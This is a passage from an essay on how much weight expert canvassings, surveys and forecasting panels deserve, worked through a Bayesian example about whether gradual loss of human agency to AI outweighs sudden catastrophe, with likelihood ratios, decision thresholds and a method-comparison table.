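A reader who has found many faults in a canvassing can easily discount it too much. In the main example, the 0.7 already reflects the leading prompt, the choice of invitees, the volunteers' motives and the chance that they would all make the same mistake. Cutting the ratio again because the 386 people count as only ten independent judgments would count those faults twice. Taking the square root of the ratio, for instance, would lower it to 1.13 and the final belief from 46% to 43%. The effective number of judgments is useful for building a ratio from individual votes, as in the example with 232 worried people. A reader who has judged the probability of the whole headline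 needs it only to explain why the ratio is so small.

Meng's effective sample size also differs from the effective number of judgments, because it measures how well the respondents represent the list, not how much their opinions reveal about the world. If all 4,000 people on Elon's list had replied, there would be no selection effect, but at *c* = 0.1 their opinions would still carry only as much information as ten independent ones.

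Counting the same finding several times causes a larger error. Worry about agency appeared in the 2022, 2025 and 2026 canvassings. Treating these as three independent reports, each with a ratio of 1.29, would give a combined ratio of 2.1 and raise a 40% belief to 59%. A fourth such report would raise it to 65%. But the organisers, the list and many of the contributors are the same, so someone who has seen the first two reports should expect the third to be similar whether or not the claim is true. The probability of a similar third report might be 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false, which gives a ratio of only 1.06. The news release, podcast interview and press coverage of the 2026 report add no evidence because they repeat its findings.

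Evidence against the claim needs a ratio too. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, loss of agency was not among the top five risks. If that result is 0.8 times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, it almost cancels the canvassing, since 1.29 × 0.8 is 1.03 and the belief ends at 41%. The 0.8 is also illustrative, but a reader who updates on Elon's report and not on this study is choosing which experts to count.

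### When the number changes a decision

Moving from 40% to 46% matters only if it changes what the alignment researcher does. Suppose that moving effort to work on gradual dangers gains *G* if the claim is true and loses *L* if it is false. The move is worth making when the probability *p* satisfies

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

A strategist whose team has spent years learning to detect deception in AI systems would give up a lot by moving. If *L* is one and a half times *G*, the threshold is 60%.

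The required likelihood ratio is the odds at the threshold divided by the prior odds. For someone starting at 40%, this is 1.5/0.67, or 2.25. The canvassing's ratio is smaller than that. If the chance of a worried majority is 0.9 when the claim is true, it would have to be 0.4 or lower when the claim is false to reach 2.25. The strategist would have to believe that, in a world where sudden catastrophe was the greater danger, a prompt about building resilience, sent to a list with many scholars of resilience, would usually fail to produce a worried majority.

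With a ratio of 1.29 and a threshold of 60%, the report changes the decision only for people who started between about 54% and 60%. Someone at 55%, for example, would end at 61% and should move. But the expected gain from moving would be less than 3% of *G*, because at 61% the two options are almost equally good. Looking for better evidence first would be sensible unless the decision were urgent.

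Smaller steps have lower thresholds. Spending two weeks on a test of whether officials notice errors planted in an AI system's recommendations could be worthwhile even at 20%. If so, the strategist should run the test at 40%, with or without the canvassing. The essays might still influence the test's design, because they suggest where errors would go unnoticed.

The strategist could also ask experts a question closer to the decision. *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* (2019) suggests that when the aim is to choose among countermeasures, an organiser can ask how much each one would reduce the risk instead of estimating the size of the risk. For alignment, experts might estimate how much spending a million dollars on each kind of work would reduce the chance of a permanent loss of human control. Those estimates would be uncertain too, but they would include the benefit of work that helps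 against both dangers, which a vote on the greater danger leaves out.

### Suggested weights for each method

The next table gives a rough likelihood ratio for one well-run example of each method when its main result supports a claim. Nobody has measured these ratios; they are judgments based on how each method works and how it has performed. The table gives mechanisms a word instead of a number because a possible mechanism is something to investigate, not yet a claim to believe.

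| Method | Near-term, measurable claims | Long-run social claims | Possible mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing | 1 to 1.5. Shares of people are not probabilities, and vague wording makes many results impossible to check | 1 to 1.3. Volunteers share a prompt and much of their reading, and the series has done poorly on social effects | High. Hundreds of people from many fields explain their reasons, so rare ideas can appear |
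| Expert survey | 1.2 to 2. The list is known, and researchers can test the wording | 1.1 to 1.5. Small changes in wording have moved forecast dates by decades | Low. Most questions have fixed answers |
| Structured elicitation | 1.5 to 3. Members can correct misunderstandings, and test questions can show whose numbers to trust | 1.2 to 2. The procedure reveals why people disagree, but success on test questions may not carry over to distant events | Medium. Members examine reasons closely, but a small panel covers less ground |
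| Forecasting tournament or panel | 2 to 5. Organisers score the forecasts, although forecasters have often underestimated AI progress | 1.1 to 1.5. Accuracy on short-term questions has not shown whose long-term views are best | Medium. Written explanations help, but questions must be ones that events can settle |

Readers of the table should start near the middle of the range and adjust for the particular study. A canvassing that used a neutral prompt and asked people to compare sudden and gradual dangers directly might deserve a ratio of 1.5 on the long-run question. The 2026 canvassing belongs near the bottom of its range for Anderson's contrast and near the top for the claim that people will lose some agency. When a panel with a good record publishes a probability for a near-term event, starting from that probability and correcting for the panel's known errors is simpler than multiplying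 ratios. For AI benchmarks, that correction would have meant expecting faster progress than the median forecast.

The ratios differ more between columns than between rows. For near-term questions, choosing a better method can triple the ratio. On long-run social questions, even the best methods usually stay below the 2.25 that the strategist needs, because nobody can yet check whether the experts are right. Several weak sources could together reach 2.25, but only if they surveyed different people, who had read different things, and used different prompts.

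### The case for ignoring canvassings

*Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* repeats an old joke about asking 1,000 people to estimate the size of the emperor's nose. Their average may have a small standard error even if none of them knows anything about the emperor. A sceptic could object to a canvassing about 2035 on the same grounds, since nobody has seen that year and combining opinions about it only produces a precise-looking figure with no knowledge behind it.

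The paper also contains the reply that someone who knows the emperor's shoe size has a little relevant information, so their estimate deserves a little credibility. Many of Elon's contributors know more than that. For example, a specialist who has studied how people rely on automation has seen early versions of the process Rehn describes. Giving such people no weight would mean believing that their opinions are unrelated to the truth, which is a strong claim about several hundred informed people.

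A more practical argument for ignoring the percentages is that nobody can tell a ratio of 1.0 from one of 1.2. Readers who try may be swayed by the vivid essays and the large number of contributors, and choose a ratio of 3 without noticing. Readers who tend to overreact like this will make better decisions if they ignore the percentages than if they try to weigh them. This is a good argument, and the threshold calculation supports it, because most decisions are the same at 40% and 46%. But it applies only to the percentages and the headline. A mechanism in an essay can be worth testing even when the vote count has a ratio of exactly 1.

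### The case for trusting them more

The best argument for greater weight is the variety of the people who answer. Broomell and Budescu describe an analysis by Robin Hogarth which showed that adding experts who think differently can be worth more than adding the most accurate ones. If *v* is the typical correlation between one person's judgments and the truth, and *r* is the typical correlation between two people's judgments, the correlation between the group's average and the truth is

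*v* × √(*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*))

The average answer of 12 specialists with *v* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.6 would have a correlation of 0.50 with the truth. For 386 people who are each half as good (*v* = 0.2) but think much more independently (*r* = 0.1), the correlation would be 0.63, so the crowd would do better than the specialists. Contributors to a canvassing also answer alone, so a confident speaker can't win over the others, as sometimes happens in meetings.

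However, the result depends heavily on *r*. If *r* is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the crowd's correlation with the truth drops to 0.36 and the specialists do better. A low *r* would not prove that people were thinking independently, either. In Broomell and Budescu's model, judges also become less similar when they are less reliable, because random errors make their answers differ. The formula also describes people who make many judgments about the same quantities, while Elon's contributors each wrote one essay in reply to a prompt that favoured certain themes. Variety is a good reason to read the essays, but it supports a larger ratio only if the organisers ask a neutral question.

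Supporters can also point out that other groups share the worry. Most of the AI conference authors in Pew's survey wanted more control over AI in their own lives, and American adults also leaned negative on individual agency. These surveys used different samples and prompts, so they deserve some weight of their own. They make it more credible that people will lose some agency, but they don't help with the comparison the strategist cares about, because neither covered it.

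Finally, the scarcity of other evidence on long-run social questions is a good reason to act on less certainty than usual, but not to give canvassings more weight. Tournaments cannot score a slow loss of control, and by the time official statistics reveal one, it may be too late to reverse. In the formula, this means a smaller *L* relative to *G* and a lower threshold. If the strategist thought that missing a gradual loss of control would be as bad as wrongly moving to work on it, *G* would equal *L* and the threshold would be 50%. Starting from 40%, the required ratio would then be 1.5, which is still more than the canvassing provides. The canvassing's ratio doesn't change, because a lack of better evidence does not make the headline any less likely to have appeared if the claim were false.
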